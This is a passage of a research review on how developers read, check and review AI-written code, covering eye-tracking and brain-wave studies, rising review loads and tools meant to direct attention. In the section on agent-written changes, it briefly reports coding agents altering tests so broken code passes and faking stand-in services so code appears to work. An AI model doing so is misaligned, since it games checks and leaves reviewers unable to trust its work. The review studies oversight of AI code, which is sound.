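| Theta/alpha ratio | Lower | Lower in the first task only |
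| Beta waves, a sign of stress | Lower | No clear difference |
| Heart rate variability (two measures) | Signs of less effort | No clear difference |
| Average skin conductance | Lower | No clear difference |
| Number and size of skin-conductance peaks | None | No clear difference |
| Average length of fixations | Shorter | No clear difference |
| Number of fixations | None | No clear difference |
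| Blink rate | Higher | Higher in the second task only |

Two of the ten measures changed as predicted, each in one task. This support is weaker than it looks because blink rate was not in the registered plan. The researchers added it later, arguing that it is an established marker of effort in code reading.

The paper also presents the brain-wave result as holding both across the whole sample and in the first task, but these are nearly the same result. The full statistical model takes the first task without AI as its reference point, so its figure for AI, −1.11, describes the first task. To get the figure for the second task, one has to add the model's adjustment of 1.27:

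```text
first task:   −1.11
second task:  −1.11 + 1.27 = +0.16
average:      about −0.5
```

Separate analyses show a change of −1.16 for the first task and +0.15 for the second. The average drop over both tasks is therefore about half the published figure, and the paper doesn't test whether that average differs from zero.

Looking at one task at a time also gives up the main advantage of the crossover design, because it compares different students rather than the same student with and without ChatGPT. Brain waves differ a great deal from person to person, and the AI condition and task order together explained only about 2% of the variation in the ratio. The extra blinking with ChatGPT in the second task could come from eye movements rather than lower effort. People often blink when they make a large shift of gaze, and only the students using ChatGPT had a reason to look across at a chat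 panel.

Undergraduates and graduate students responded similarly to AI, though 60 students are too few to rule out a modest difference. The overall result is weak evidence that writing code with ChatGPT takes less effort.

#### Performance, and what the students thought of it

The researchers had planned to run each program against a set of tests and record how long the students took. Neither measure was useful, because no student's program compiled and ran successfully against the tests, and every student used the full 20 minutes. The researchers instead scored the unfinished code by hand, giving credit for each part that was right or partly right. The assistant was GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, and students with a current one might well have finished.

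Skin conductance was clearly related to these scores only when students worked without AI. Early in the task, a higher average level went with better scores and larger peaks went with worse ones, which fits the idea that steady engagement helps and stress doesn't. Halfway through, students who blinked more tended to do worse with ChatGPT and better without it. If more blinking means less effort, the students who did better were working harder than the others with ChatGPT but less hard without it, which suggests that blink rate is a poor guide to performance.

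Burelli and colleagues expected AI to change the link between how students rated a task and how well they did on it, but didn't predict whether the link would become stronger or weaker. Among the six NASA-TLX ratings, they found a clear change only for physical demand. Students who rated physical demand high tended to score worse without AI but not with it, which is hard to interpret for desk work.

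Students' ratings of their own performance are more relevant to checking, because a developer who can't tell whether their work is good won't know when to look again. The researchers conclude that students could still judge their performance accurately when they used AI, but their model doesn't establish this. Students who rated themselves highly had about 3.1 times the odds of a high score when they worked without AI, but the model implies only about 1.4 times the odds when they worked with it. The difference was not significant (p = .079), so it is unclear whether AI made students worse judges of their own work. The standard NASA-TLX also runs this rating from perfect to failure, so a high number would mean a poor performance unless the researchers reversed the scale, and they don't report doing so.

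The paper doesn't compare how much effort the students felt on average with and without AI, so it can't show whether they noticed the drop in effort that their brain waves suggest.

### Less effort than what?

Both results could be right, because AI did a different job in each experiment. Gemini gave students more to read, and they still had to understand the same code. ChatGPT did part of the work that students would otherwise have done. With the shop function, a developer who asks an assistant to explain the ten lines has to read the explanation as well as the code. If the assistant writes the ten lines instead, the developer doesn't have to work out the loop or type it, but then has to compare a line 8 they didn't write with the rule.

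Checking AI-written code therefore probably takes less effort than writing the same code from scratch, at least when the code is routine. It may not take less effort than checking a colleague's code, and an assistant's explanation may add to the work. Burelli and colleagues summarise brain-imaging research in which understanding code mainly engages a network on the left side of the brain, while writing it engages regions on both sides. This is another reason not to treat the two as interchangeable, but the findings come from separate experiments with different tasks, so they don't show which is harder.

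The two instruments could also give conflicting results for the same person. A student who glances between a chat window and the code may have little attention left to notice a buzz on the arm, but may also do less of the sustained problem-solving that raises the theta/alpha ratio. Neither experiment used both instruments, so it is unclear how much of the difference in their results comes from the tasks and how much from the measurements.

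### When people misjudge their own effort

Developers decide when to take a break partly by how tired they feel. If checking code with an AI tires them more than they notice, they may keep going after they have become careless. Suppose a developer normally feels tired after 90 minutes of reviewing and starts to miss things after 100, so they stop in time. If managing an assistant makes them start missing things after 80 minutes, but they still don't feel tired until 90, they will spend ten minutes approving code they think they have read properly. These numbers are invented, and button presses that are 11% slower don't mean a person tires 11% sooner.

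People could also make the opposite mistake. Because checking is dull, they might overestimate how tiring it is and stop while they could still find faults. Reviewers who say AI-written code exhausts them may be making either mistake.

There is better evidence that people misjudge how much time AI saves them. Burelli and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by Becker and colleagues in which experienced open-source developers took 19% longer with AI tools, but estimated afterwards that the tools had made them 20% faster. White and colleagues cite an experiment by Yu and colleagues in which people expected AI to make tasks significantly faster, apparently because the work felt easier, but it made no difference to their speed. A developer who makes this mistake might plan too little time for checking, even if they aren't tired.

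Neither of the 2026 experiments shows how long people can keep checking code carefully. White's students worked for at most nine minutes before a questionnaire and a minute's rest, and Burelli's worked for 20 minutes at a time. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) looks at a problem that may appear only later. It measures pupil size, heart rate and self-rated mental effort, then asks students about the tasks when they can no longer see their code. According to its full title, students performed better with ChatGPT but retained less. A developer who retains less of the morning's code has less to compare the afternoon's changes with, even if they don't feel tired.

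## What happens to review when AI agents write whole changes?

When AI agents write whole changes, people review a smaller share of them and comment less often on the ones they review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed one software company while its developers roughly doubled their output of pull requests. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from 39% to 21%. It is much less clear whether more faults got through.

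### Code that nobody watched being written

A developer who types a function remembers at least some of the decisions behind it. An agent may work alone for ten minutes and return 600 changed lines in 12 files, and the developer who requested them knows little more about the code than a colleague would. Some developers send such changes to reviewers without reading them. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) quotes a reviewer who complained online of feeling like "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code".

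The reason for a line can also be missing. Suppose the developer asks only for "delivery charges at the checkout", and the agent finds "free delivery over 50" on an old help page. It writes `subtotal > 50` and a matching comment. The code, the comment and the description of the change are consistent, so only someone who knows the shop's current rule can tell that line 8 is wrong. If a reviewer asks why the line uses "greater than", the developer may not know.

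*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports how code review changed at a large software company. Among reviewers who were already working before AI-assisted coding, 49% said that developers were now more often unable to explain or justify their own changes, and 26% said less often. Written descriptions seem to have improved, though, since 47% said that they lacked needed context less often than before and 20% said more often. An agent can easily write a fluent description even if nobody has checked it against what the company wants.

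Tests are weaker evidence when the agent that wrote the code also writes them. If an agent wrongly codes delivery as free only above 50, it could also write a test that expects a basket of exactly 50 to cost 55 with delivery, and the test would pass. Baltes and colleagues quote developers who caught agents changing tests so that broken code passed. In one case, an agent invented outside services and then wrote stand-ins for them, so the code appeared to work.

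### How much can one person read in a day?

In their experiment with AI labels, Khojah and colleagues allowed up to ten minutes for a file of about 77 lines, or about 462 lines an hour. The table applies that rate to the average developer at the company that He and colleagues studied.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lines changed per developer per month | 5,246 | 12,505 |
| Active days per month | 14.1 | 15.2 |
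| Lines changed per active day | 372 | 823 |
| Time for one person to read them | 48 minutes | 1 hour 47 minutes |
| Time for two people to read them | 1 hour 37 minutes | 3 hours 34 minutes |

A developer would just about have time in a working week to read everything carefully once. The median respondent in Newman and colleagues' survey spent 6 to 10 hours a week on review, which is enough to read roughly 550 to 920 lines a day over five days.

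Two people have to read agent-written code if the team wants as many people to understand it as before. A developer who typed the code had already gone through every line, so only the reviewer had to read it. When an agent writes the code, the developer has to read it too. Reading time per developer then more than quadruples, from 48 minutes a day to over three and a half hours, although daily output only slightly more than doubles.

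The result depends heavily on the reading rate. Khojah's participants had up to ten minutes, so they may have read faster than that limit implies. Nobody scored how many faults they found. On one complex block of 25 labelled lines, they spent about 40 seconds looking at the code. At that speed a person could read 823 lines in 22 minutes, but might well miss the `>` on line 8. The line counts also include deleted lines and tests, some of which need little reading.

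Review load can be much heavier than average on some teams and some days. Baltes and colleagues quote a developer whose team received 30 pull requests a day for six reviewers. If each pull request had one reviewer and was about 288 lines long, the average at He's company in April 2026, each reviewer would spend just over three hours a day on review.

### Approval in advance

A developer can have an agent ask before each edit or command, or can give permission in advance for one kind of command, a whole session, or everything. A developer who gives permission in advance accepts code before it exists, so they can't inspect it first. They can still read the code afterwards, as some programmers did with Copilot's suggestions, but there is now far more of it and nothing forces them to read it.

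How much this matters depends on what the agent is allowed to do. If it can only edit files on the developer's machine, a later review can still catch the error on line 8 before it overcharges a customer. If the team lets it merge changes whenever the tests pass, the team accepts in advance any fault the tests don't cover.

Organisations disagree about whether a person must review changes written by AI agents. Newman and colleagues report that the security organisation OWASP and the Debian operating system project require human review of every pull request. StrongDM, a software company, instructs its agents that people must not review the code.

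None of the 2026 studies discussed here measures how often developers let agents act without asking for approval. The nearest figures are for changes merged without human review, which is different because a developer may approve every command an agent runs and then merge the result without a review, or let the agent run freely and read every line at the end. Late in He and colleagues' study, the company began to approve some pull requests automatically after an AI review, but the paper doesn't report what share of pull requests this was.

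### One company's doubled output

In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their monthly merged pull requests within a year. He and colleagues obtained records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

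AI probably didn't cause the whole increase. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI with that of colleagues in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI use multiplied output by 1.46, but even that estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Reviewers had to deal with the extra pull requests whatever the cause.

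Company-wide, the number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times. AI reviewers handled much of the additional work, and the share of pull requests they reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. The next table combines the growth in pull requests with the shares that people reviewed. Its figures are approximate because the published shares are rounded and may not start from exactly the same months as the volume figure.

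| What people did | Before, per 100 pull requests | April 2026, in the same length of time |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more pull requests in total than before, but the number that nobody reviewed grew about ninefold, and the number approved without comment nearly tripled. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, which suggests that reviewers had little spare time for detailed reviews and handled most of the extra load with quick approvals.

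Neither a silent approval nor a keystroke in an editor's log shows how closely anybody read the code. He and colleagues had no gaze recordings, and the other 2026 studies in this section used logs, surveys, interviews or online posts. None of the eye-tracking experiments in earlier sections recorded developers reading an agent's change across many files, so it is unclear which files they would open or how far they would read.

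The remaining reviewers don't seem to have reviewed AI-written code less carefully than other code. After adjusting for author, month and size, He and colleagues found that AI-labelled pull requests received about 9% more human comments than others and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge. A heavy review load may have reduced attention to all code.

### What flat revert rates show

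A revert is a change that undoes an earlier one, usually because the earlier one caused trouble. At the company in He and colleagues' study, the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly, and the share that merged fell only from 91% to 85%. He and colleagues take these small changes as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That is fair, because if the doubled output had been full of obviously broken code, developers would probably have reverted much more of it.

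But flat rates don't show that anybody read the code carefully. The merge rate depends on how strict reviewers are, so it can stay high because the code is good or because reviewers approve almost everything. The number of reverts also depends on more than the number of faults.

```text
reverts = faulty changes merged
          × chance that somebody notices the fault
          × chance that they undo the change instead of patching it
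```

Suppose a team merges 1,000 changes, of which 40 are faulty. The team notices half of the faulty changes and reverts half of those, which makes 10 reverts. Then review becomes shallower, and 80 of the next 1,000 changes are faulty. Developers also know the code less well, so they notice only a quarter of the faulty changes. If they still revert half of the ones they notice, the revert rate stays at 10 per 1,000, even though the number of unnoticed faulty changes has tripled from 20 to 60.

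The wrong sign on line 8 probably wouldn't cause a revert anyway, because a developer who found it would only need to add one character. Such fixes appear in the records as new pull requests. For developers using AI as heavily as they did in April 2026, He and colleagues estimate that bug-fix pull requests grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. They had no access to the company's list of reported bugs, so they couldn't tell whether developers were fixing new faults or old ones.

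The study tested whether AI-labelled pull requests led to more fixes. Pull request authors were more likely to open a bug fix in the same project within a week of merging an AI-labelled pull request, but they were also more likely to open a new feature, by nearly the same amount, so they seem to have been busier in general. The test counts only fixes by the same author within two weeks at most, so it would miss a colleague's fix a month later.

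In the paper, AI-labelled pull requests were 6.7 percentage points less likely to be reverts after the company set its target. This means they were less likely to undo other people's changes. The figure doesn't measure how often people had to undo AI-written changes.

### Public projects give conflicting answers

In public code on GitHub, human review of agents' work has become more common. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, which shares two authors with the company study, found that no person had reviewed over 50% of merged agent-written pull requests in mid-2025. By early 2026 that share had fallen to about 14%, close to the steady rate for human-written ones. Developers in these projects seem to have often merged agents' work unchecked at first and then learned to review it.

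However, the reviewer was often the developer who had given the agent the task. In the same data, that developer was the only reviewer for 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, while the comparable figure for human-written ones was 21.5%. Whether agents' code gets more or less independent review than human code depends on whether that developer counts as an independent reviewer. This is debatable, because the developer didn't write the code but did choose the task, wants it finished, and may share the agent's misunderstanding of it.

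*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79.0% of merged pull requests made by a person together with AI had no review or comment from anybody except the contributor. That figure can't be compared directly with figures from companies where colleagues are expected to review code, because many open-source projects have only one active developer, who has nobody to ask for a review.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. In a typical quarter, the share of pull requests reviewed by someone other than the author was lower for AI-assisted pull requests than for others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted by contributor. That would happen if a few prolific people merged many unreviewed AI-assisted changes while most people had their code reviewed at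 the usual rate. Comments per thousand lines fell for pull requests both with and without traces of AI, which is consistent with heavier workloads reducing reviewers' attention generally.

It is also unclear whether agents' changes get less discussion. Agarwal and colleagues found less, but *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments on average than human ones, even though all five agents' pull requests merged faster. Bots can easily distort such counts. At He's company, bots wrote about half of all comments, so including them would have made the discussion look lively even though people were saying less.

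### What reviewers say they require

Reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written changes. *Plausible Is Not Enough* reports a survey of 239 practitioners in 31 countries, 78% of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-authored pull requests. Each respondent answered matching questions about pull requests written mainly by people and those written mainly by AI.

| Answer | Human-written | AI-written |
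|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Approve once tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Approve once they have reasoned through the critical cases themselves | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Run or inspect tests to check difficult logic | 52.1% | 65.0% |
| Rewrite some of the difficult logic to check it | 11.1% | 20.5% |
| Block approval if part of the change remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
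| Pause the review because ownership is unclear | 14.6% | 29.3% |

Reviewers said they run tests more often for AI-written code but are less willing to approve a change because its tests pass. This makes sense if an agent may have written both the code and the tests. Running the tests is still useful, but somebody also has to check that their expected results are correct.

Reasoning through the critical cases takes much longer than checking that tests pass, so reviewers say they want the slowest form of evidence for the kind of code that arrives in the greatest volume. The survey didn't measure the time they spent. They reported using about three methods to check difficult logic for both kinds of code, so they may be replacing one check with another rather than adding more.

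These answers are self-reported. Asking about the two kinds of code side by side encourages people to describe a difference, though about half of the respondents gave the same basis for approval in both cases. Reviewers at He's company appear more relaxed, since AI-labelled pull requests merged at the same rate as others and about half of all pull requests got a silent approval. These are different groups of reviewers, so this doesn't prove that the survey's respondents were wrong about themselves. But reviewers can block an uncertain change only if they notice something uncertain in it, and they may not if they skim 800 lines.

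### How load could wear reviewers down

Agarwal and colleagues tried to explain how load affects review by studying what practitioners write about it. They collected 38,709 blog articles and Reddit threads, used a language model to find the relevant ones, and drew a sample of 3,100 from 2025 and 2026. The model attached short descriptive codes to passages, each tied to a quotation. The researchers then worked out the causal links largely by hand, arriving at 26 factors and 67 relationships. The "opinions" in the paper's title are documents, about 2,700 of which contributed quotations.

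The main effect comes from volume: when each reviewer has more pull requests, they read each one less closely and find fewer faults. The load also makes them less willing to review well. AI-written code tends to look tidy, which may lower a reviewer's guard, and often nobody can explain the reason for it. Reviewers who are suspicious of the code, however, read it more closely and more slowly.

Under this theory, quick approvals also make later quick approvals more likely. A developer who approves the delivery function after a quick look learns little about how the checkout works. When an agent changes the checkout again a month later, the developer knows less to compare the new code with, and is more likely to approve that quickly too. If this is right, a team could appear to cope for months while its ability to review declines. Even careful reviewers might lose this knowledge if they look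 only at the overall design and leave the individual lines to AI.

Agarwal and colleagues present all this as a theory to test. A claim can appear in hundreds of online posts about code review without being true, because the people who write them include many enthusiasts, vendors and people describing a recent disaster, and an AI may have written some of the posts.

Baltes and colleagues' evidence is more biased. They searched Reddit and Hacker News in September 2025 for the exact phrase "ai slop", a term for low-quality AI output, and analysed 1,154 posts. People who use that phrase are mostly unhappy already, so the posts can't show how common the problem is. They are better evidence of how work moves from the author, who saves time by not reading the agent's code, to the reviewer, who has to read it. The two studies drew on some of the same Reddit forums, so their agreement is weaker evidence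 than agreement between independent sources would be.

Newman and colleagues give a better idea of how widespread the strain is, at least at one company. They interviewed 24 developers, most of them with heavy review loads, then surveyed a random sample of people who had recently commented on a pull request. They analysed 2,590 responses from July and August 2026. The response rate was 9%, and people who feel strongly about review may have been more likely to answer.

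Of the respondents who could compare review with the time before AI-assisted coding, 56% agreed that reviewing now drained them more, and 24% disagreed. In the same group, 53% said they had less patience and focus for it, and 19% disagreed. About 35% of respondents said their reviews were less thorough than they wanted at least half the time. This supports the theory's link between load and shallow reading, though tired people may also judge their own work harshly. These answers don't show how many faults the reviewers missed.

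One interviewee described suddenly losing the patience to read line by line, as if a switch had flipped. That may be more realistic than a steady decline. The budget above assumes that someone can read as carefully in the fourth hour as in the first, and the experiments on mental effort in the previous section were far too short to test that.

### Reviewers who use AI to review

Many reviewers respond to the volume by using AI themselves. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 82% had used it for review. Among those asked how they used it, the most common use was to understand a pull request and decide where to look, at 79%. AI drafted comments for 46%, who posted only the ones they chose, while 23% let it post comments automatically and unedited, which is another way of approving its work in advance.

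Among respondents, 78% said AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68% said it had made them faster. But 46% also said that at least half the time they worried that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI. Both can be true, since an AI reviewer may find a forgotten error check that the person would have missed, while the person reads the rest of the change less closely because the AI has already checked it. The combined review could then be better or worse than before, and the 46% figure doesn't show which, because it measures only worry.

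That worry has some basis, since 54% said AI comments missed important issues at least half the time. If reviewers read less code themselves, they will notice fewer of these missed issues, and the AI reviewer will seem more reliable than it is.

People who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume than people who hadn't. This is probably because overloaded reviewers turn to AI, but the survey offers no evidence that AI helps them keep up. Someone still has to check the AI's comments, and 28% said these were hard or slow to verify at least half the time.

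Practitioners disagree about whether automated review improves quality, and Agarwal and colleagues mark that relationship as contested in their theory. One article in their collection claims that a commercial AI reviewer catches about 82% of planted bugs. Others complain that such tools catch style problems but miss faults that appear only under heavy use. Neither the claim nor the complaints come from a controlled test.

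An AI reviewer also can't catch a mistake about the rule if it has only the same wrong information as the agent that wrote the code. In the delivery example, free delivery starts above 50 in the old help page, the comment, the test and line 8. A second AI that compares them would find nothing wrong and could describe the change as well tested. The reviewer who knows that the shop changed its rule would see the problem in a few seconds, but only if they look at line 8.

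## Can tools and rules direct attention to the code that needs it?

Tools can change where developers look and how they feel about the work. It is much less clear whether developers then catch more faults, because none of the main experiments on these tools counted how many they caught.

| Remedy | Effect on attention or opinion | Effect on performance |
|---|---|---|
| Hide suggestions the developer would probably reject | Not measured | Not measured |
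| Reveal code gradually | Fewer, longer fixations | Nearly equal quiz scores for two ways of revealing it |
| Offer a side chat while an agent works | Less time in other tabs, more mental effort | Not measured |
| Keep the prompt with the code | Nearly half of reviewers used it | Not measured |
| Rewrite code in response to gaze | Code rated more readable | Better understanding of the rewritten code |
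| Show novices where experts looked | Reading order closer to the experts' | No clear change in speed or scores |

### Showing fewer suggestions

Jiang and colleagues designed their acceptance predictor, CSAP, to filter out suggestions that the developer would probably reject. Filtering would reduce interruptions, and developers might read the remaining suggestions more carefully.

The researchers tested the filter on old logs, not with developers at work. It would have hidden 98.5% of the suggestions that developers rejected, but also 13.6% of those they accepted. The table shows the results of applying these rates to 1,000 suggestions, of which developers accept about 100.

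| | Shown | Hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Developer would accept | 86 | 14 |
| Developer would reject | 14 | 886 |

The editor would show about 100 suggestions instead of 1,000, and the developer would miss 14 they wanted. The company's existing filter did far worse on the same logs. It would have hidden 85% of the accepted suggestions but only 62% of the rejected ones, so hiding suggestions at random would have been better.

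But the network predicts whether a developer will accept a suggestion, not whether the code is correct. Suppose 10 of the 100 accepted suggestions contain a fault that the developer missed. The network has no information about the suggested code, so it would probably let through eight or nine of the ten.

The filter could even make developers check less. They reject nine in ten unfiltered suggestions, so they have a reason to look before pressing Tab. Looking might start to seem unnecessary with the filter, because they would want about 86 of every 100 suggestions they saw. In the flight simulation described earlier, people with constantly reliable automation divided their attention less well. It would take a live trial to find out whether the same happens with code.

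A live filter would also change its own inputs, an effect that tests on old logs can't measure. One of its best predictors is the share of suggestions that the developer accepted over the past week. If the filter counted only the suggestions it showed, that share would jump from about 10% to about 86%, and the filter would probably let more suggestions through. If it counted hidden suggestions as unaccepted, the share would fall slightly, and the filter might hide more.

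### Revealing code gradually

Chat assistants often display code piece by piece as the model produces it. In *From Tokens to Structure*, Su, Brasser and colleagues (2026) tested a different order, called structured rendering, which shows the outline of each statement before the details. In the shop function, an `if` with an empty condition would appear first, then `subtotal > 50`, then the `return` below it. Because the comparison would appear on its own, the developer would have a good moment to check it against the rule on line 2.

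Fifty-three programmers with at least basic Java experience each read three short programs. One appeared all at once, one appeared character by character, and one appeared in the structured order. The programmers had 34 seconds with each program, then took one quiz from memory and another with the code in view. Gaze recordings from 44 of them were usable.

When code appeared gradually, people made fewer and longer fixations, moved their eyes shorter distances, and followed line order more closely. Some of this was inevitable, since they couldn't look at code that hadn't appeared yet. But several participants said the gradual display made them read every part, and one said they jumped around more and noticed fewer details when the whole program was visible.

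The structured order produced longer fixations than the character-by-character display, but quiz scores were almost the same. On seven-question quizzes, participants answering from memory averaged 4.36 with the structured order and 4.43 with the character-by-character display. With the code in view, they averaged 5.00 and 4.93, respectively. The quizzes tested recall and understanding, and participants did not have to find faults.

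The size of the gaze differences is uncertain. The paper reports several values of about 5 for Cohen's *d*, which measures the gap between averages in standard deviations. Values that large would mean the conditions hardly overlapped. They look like test statistics in the wrong column, because a value of 2.595 appears beside a p-value of .009, which matches a z-score of 2.595. The differences between gradual and complete display are therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, but they may be small.

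Slowing the display also makes developers wait longer. Su and colleagues showed a new word or symbol every 200 to 340 milliseconds so that people could follow. The shop function has about 50 of these, so it would take 10 to 17 seconds to appear. At the speed they cite for GPT-5 models, about 99 tokens a second, it would take half a second. Many participants said they usually wait for an assistant to finish before reading, and some switch to another tab. A display slow enough to read could therefore lead people to stop paying attention.

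### Marking the lines to check

An editor could instead mark the code most likely to need editing, so that developers spend their few seconds there. Suppose it marks two lines out of ten, and the marks include the faulty line 70% of the time. Somebody who reads only the marked lines can catch at most 70% of the faults. That is an improvement for a developer who would have skimmed, but one who would have read all ten lines could miss faults they would otherwise have caught.

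If the editor marks the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability, it will miss faults in tokens with a high probability. For example, a model that took "over 50" from an old help page might give the incorrect `>` a high probability.

Highlighting seems to change where people look more reliably than it improves their understanding. Khojah's highlighted banners drew extra looking time, but nobody scored the reviews. According to *GazePrinter*, Park and colleagues tested 62 people with and without highlighted blocks of code, and found that the highlighting changed novices' gaze but not their comprehension. In a more encouraging study by Cheng and colleagues, 39 participants reviewed six small programs, and guidance based on other people's gaze made the reviews more efficient. Neither Park's nor Cheng's experiment marked predicted errors, so they are only indirect evidence about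 whether marking them would help.

### Making developers answer before they accept

Cognitive forcing means making people think before they can accept a system's answer. A code editor could make the developer wait, explain the code, or predict its output. For the shop function, it could prompt the developer to enter what a basket worth exactly 50 should cost, then run the code and show 55. A developer who knew the rule would discover the error without reading the code. Asking "Have you checked this code?" would work much less well, because people can click "yes" by reflex.

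*Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which deliberate delays encouraged reflection and reduced over-reliance on automation. This makes the approach promising, but it doesn't show how many coding errors a question would help developers catch. Extra time alone may not help. In Kaufman and Murali's study, exact explanations added about 20 seconds per answer without significantly improving programmers' accuracy.

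The earlier break-even calculation roughly shows when a question is worth asking. Suppose a question takes 15 seconds to answer and a missed error takes 30 extra minutes to fix.

```text
share of errors the question must catch
    = 15 seconds / (chance of an error × 1,800 seconds)

5% of suggestions wrong:   15 / 90 = 17%
1% of suggestions wrong:   15 / 18 = 83%
```

If the tool is usually right, asking developers a question before every acceptance would rarely be worth the interruption. It would make more sense to ask only about risky code, such as billing rules, where errors do more harm.

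Prompts can also irritate developers. Pu and colleagues interviewed 12 people who use agents daily, and the participants wanted help that was easy to ignore. One expected to react to a prominent prompt with "don't tell me what to do." The researchers also dropped an early design that showed cards during waits, because the cards drew too much attention. This preference is hard to reconcile with cognitive forcing, which requires questions that developers can't ignore. Developers may answer such questions carelessly or turn the feature off.

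### Using the wait while an agent works

Developers can check an agent's decisions while it works, without waiting any longer. Ten of the 12 people Pu and colleagues interviewed said they often watched the agent to catch mistakes. One had stopped a run because the agent was looking in the wrong folder. But most found the agent's running account of its work hard to follow.

The researchers built Sidecar, a side chat that uses this account to list decisions the user's prompt left open, along with ideas to explore. In the delivery example, it could list "free delivery only above 50" while the agent was still working, so the developer would see the wrong rule in plain English before it became one green line among hundreds. This works well for an error like the one on line 8, but only if Sidecar lists the cutoff as a decision.

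Sixteen people tested Sidecar, each doing one task with it and one without. Only eight built web tools, and the other eight generated videos. The typical wait was just over a minute. Participants spent 13% of their waiting time in other browser tabs with Sidecar, compared with 35% without it. These figures leave out time spent outside the browser. Participants also felt less scattered and more involved in the agent's work with Sidecar.

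Participants also reported more mental demand when using Sidecar: the median rating was 5.0 out of 7 with it and 2.5 without it. Some of that effort went into thinking about the task and some into working out how the suggestions related to what the agent was doing.

Six participants said they discovered unwanted decisions while the agent was still running. One realised the agent was building the wrong kind of game and intervened. This is the closest any of these tests came to measuring whether people caught faults. But the researchers didn't count the unwanted decisions that remained in the finished work, so it is unclear whether people missed fewer of them with Sidecar.

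Many participants also paid more attention to Sidecar than to the code in the main chat. That could be a problem, because a developer who checks the list instead of the code will miss anything the list leaves out. Even a correct item helps only if the reader considers it their responsibility. One designer ignored real gaps in an algorithm because she had left that part to the agent. A reader could easily ignore a billing rule for the same reason.

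### Keeping the prompt with the code

If the team stores the prompt with the code, a reviewer can check the code against what the developer asked for. For example, one file in Khojah and colleagues' experiment has a function called `celsius_to_kelvin` with a comment that describes it as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. The formula suggests that the comment is wrong, and the reviewer can confirm this from the prompt, which was for a Celsius-to-Kelvin conversion.

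A record like this is harder to use with agents. A developer may send an agent 30 messages, some of which overrule earlier ones, and a reviewer needs to know which instructions still apply. The messages also don't show what the agent decided on its own. If the only instruction was "add delivery charges to the checkout", the prompt gives no reason to question a cutoff of "above 50". A list of the agent's decisions, like Sidecar's, would include that cutoff, so a team might want to keep both the list and the messages.

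Khojah's experiment doesn't show whether having the prompt helps reviewers to find more faults.

### Changing the code in response to gaze

Elfares and colleagues used readers' gaze to change the code rather than to direct their attention. When a reader's average gaze measures suggest difficulty, their system sends Copilot a description of these signs, and Copilot rewrites the code.

This remedy has the clearest measured gain of those covered here. The 25 participants understood the rewritten code faster and more accurately than code they had improved with their own prompts, and they found it more readable. But the study didn't test whether they would notice errors in the code. If Copilot tidied the shop function and kept the `>`, the function would be easier to read but would still overcharge the same customers. Somebody also has to check the rewrite, because it is new AI-written code.

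The system's published prompts don't show Copilot which lines gave the reader trouble, either. They include only the reader's averages for the whole piece of code, so Copilot's choice of what to change is a guess, even though the paper says the system selectively rewrites the aspects of the code that caused difficulty.

Even a system that tracked gaze line by line would have trouble finding faults, because a developer who reads a faulty line such as `subtotal > 50` without noticing the error would show no sign of difficulty. Khojah and colleagues report that an experiment by Park and colleagues found no difference in total review time between logically correct and incorrect code. If that holds more widely, a tool could use long gazes to find code that is hard to read, but they would be a poor guide to which code is wrong.

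### Following experts' eyes

*GazePrinter* is the most direct test here of guiding attention, because it showed novices where experts had looked. The researchers used gaze recordings from three experienced programmers reading a small library-management program. A plug-in then ranked the ten files the experts had looked at most and put coloured bars in the margin beside the lines that drew their attention.

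Forty novices took part, and the analysis covers 19 with the plug-in and 19 without it. They read the program, then tried to make two small changes, one of them to the colour of a button.

| First task | With expert gaze | Without | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the experts' file order | 45 | 63 | .021 |
| Overlap with the lines experts read | 0.26 | 0.33 | Not given |
| Time spent reading | 546 s | 518 s | .42 |
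| Time spent on the changes | 581 s | 597 s | .55 |
| Average score | 0.20 | 0.24 | .65 |
| Self-rated understanding, out of 10 | 5.1 | 3.9 | .06 |
| Self-rated workload, out of 20 | 10.8 | 12.1 | .17 |

The guided novices opened files in an order closer to the experts', but they took 12 seconds longer in total and scored 0.04 points less. Both differences are small enough to be chance, so the result is no evidence that the guidance did harm and only weak evidence that it did no good. Each change was worth up to one point, and most people in both groups scored little or nothing, so the task could easily have been too hard for a benefit to show.

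The guided novices' attention also matched the experts' only roughly, and it overlapped less with the lines that experts read than the control group's did. The researchers attribute this to the control group reading most of the program, and so covering more of the experts' lines.

Guided novices rated their understanding more than a point higher but scored no better. The difference in ratings narrowly missed statistical significance. If it is real, that would be a problem for people deciding whether to accept code, because they would feel surer of their judgement without being right more often. About 80% of the people who tried the plug-in said it was useful, which shows that satisfaction can reveal little about performance.

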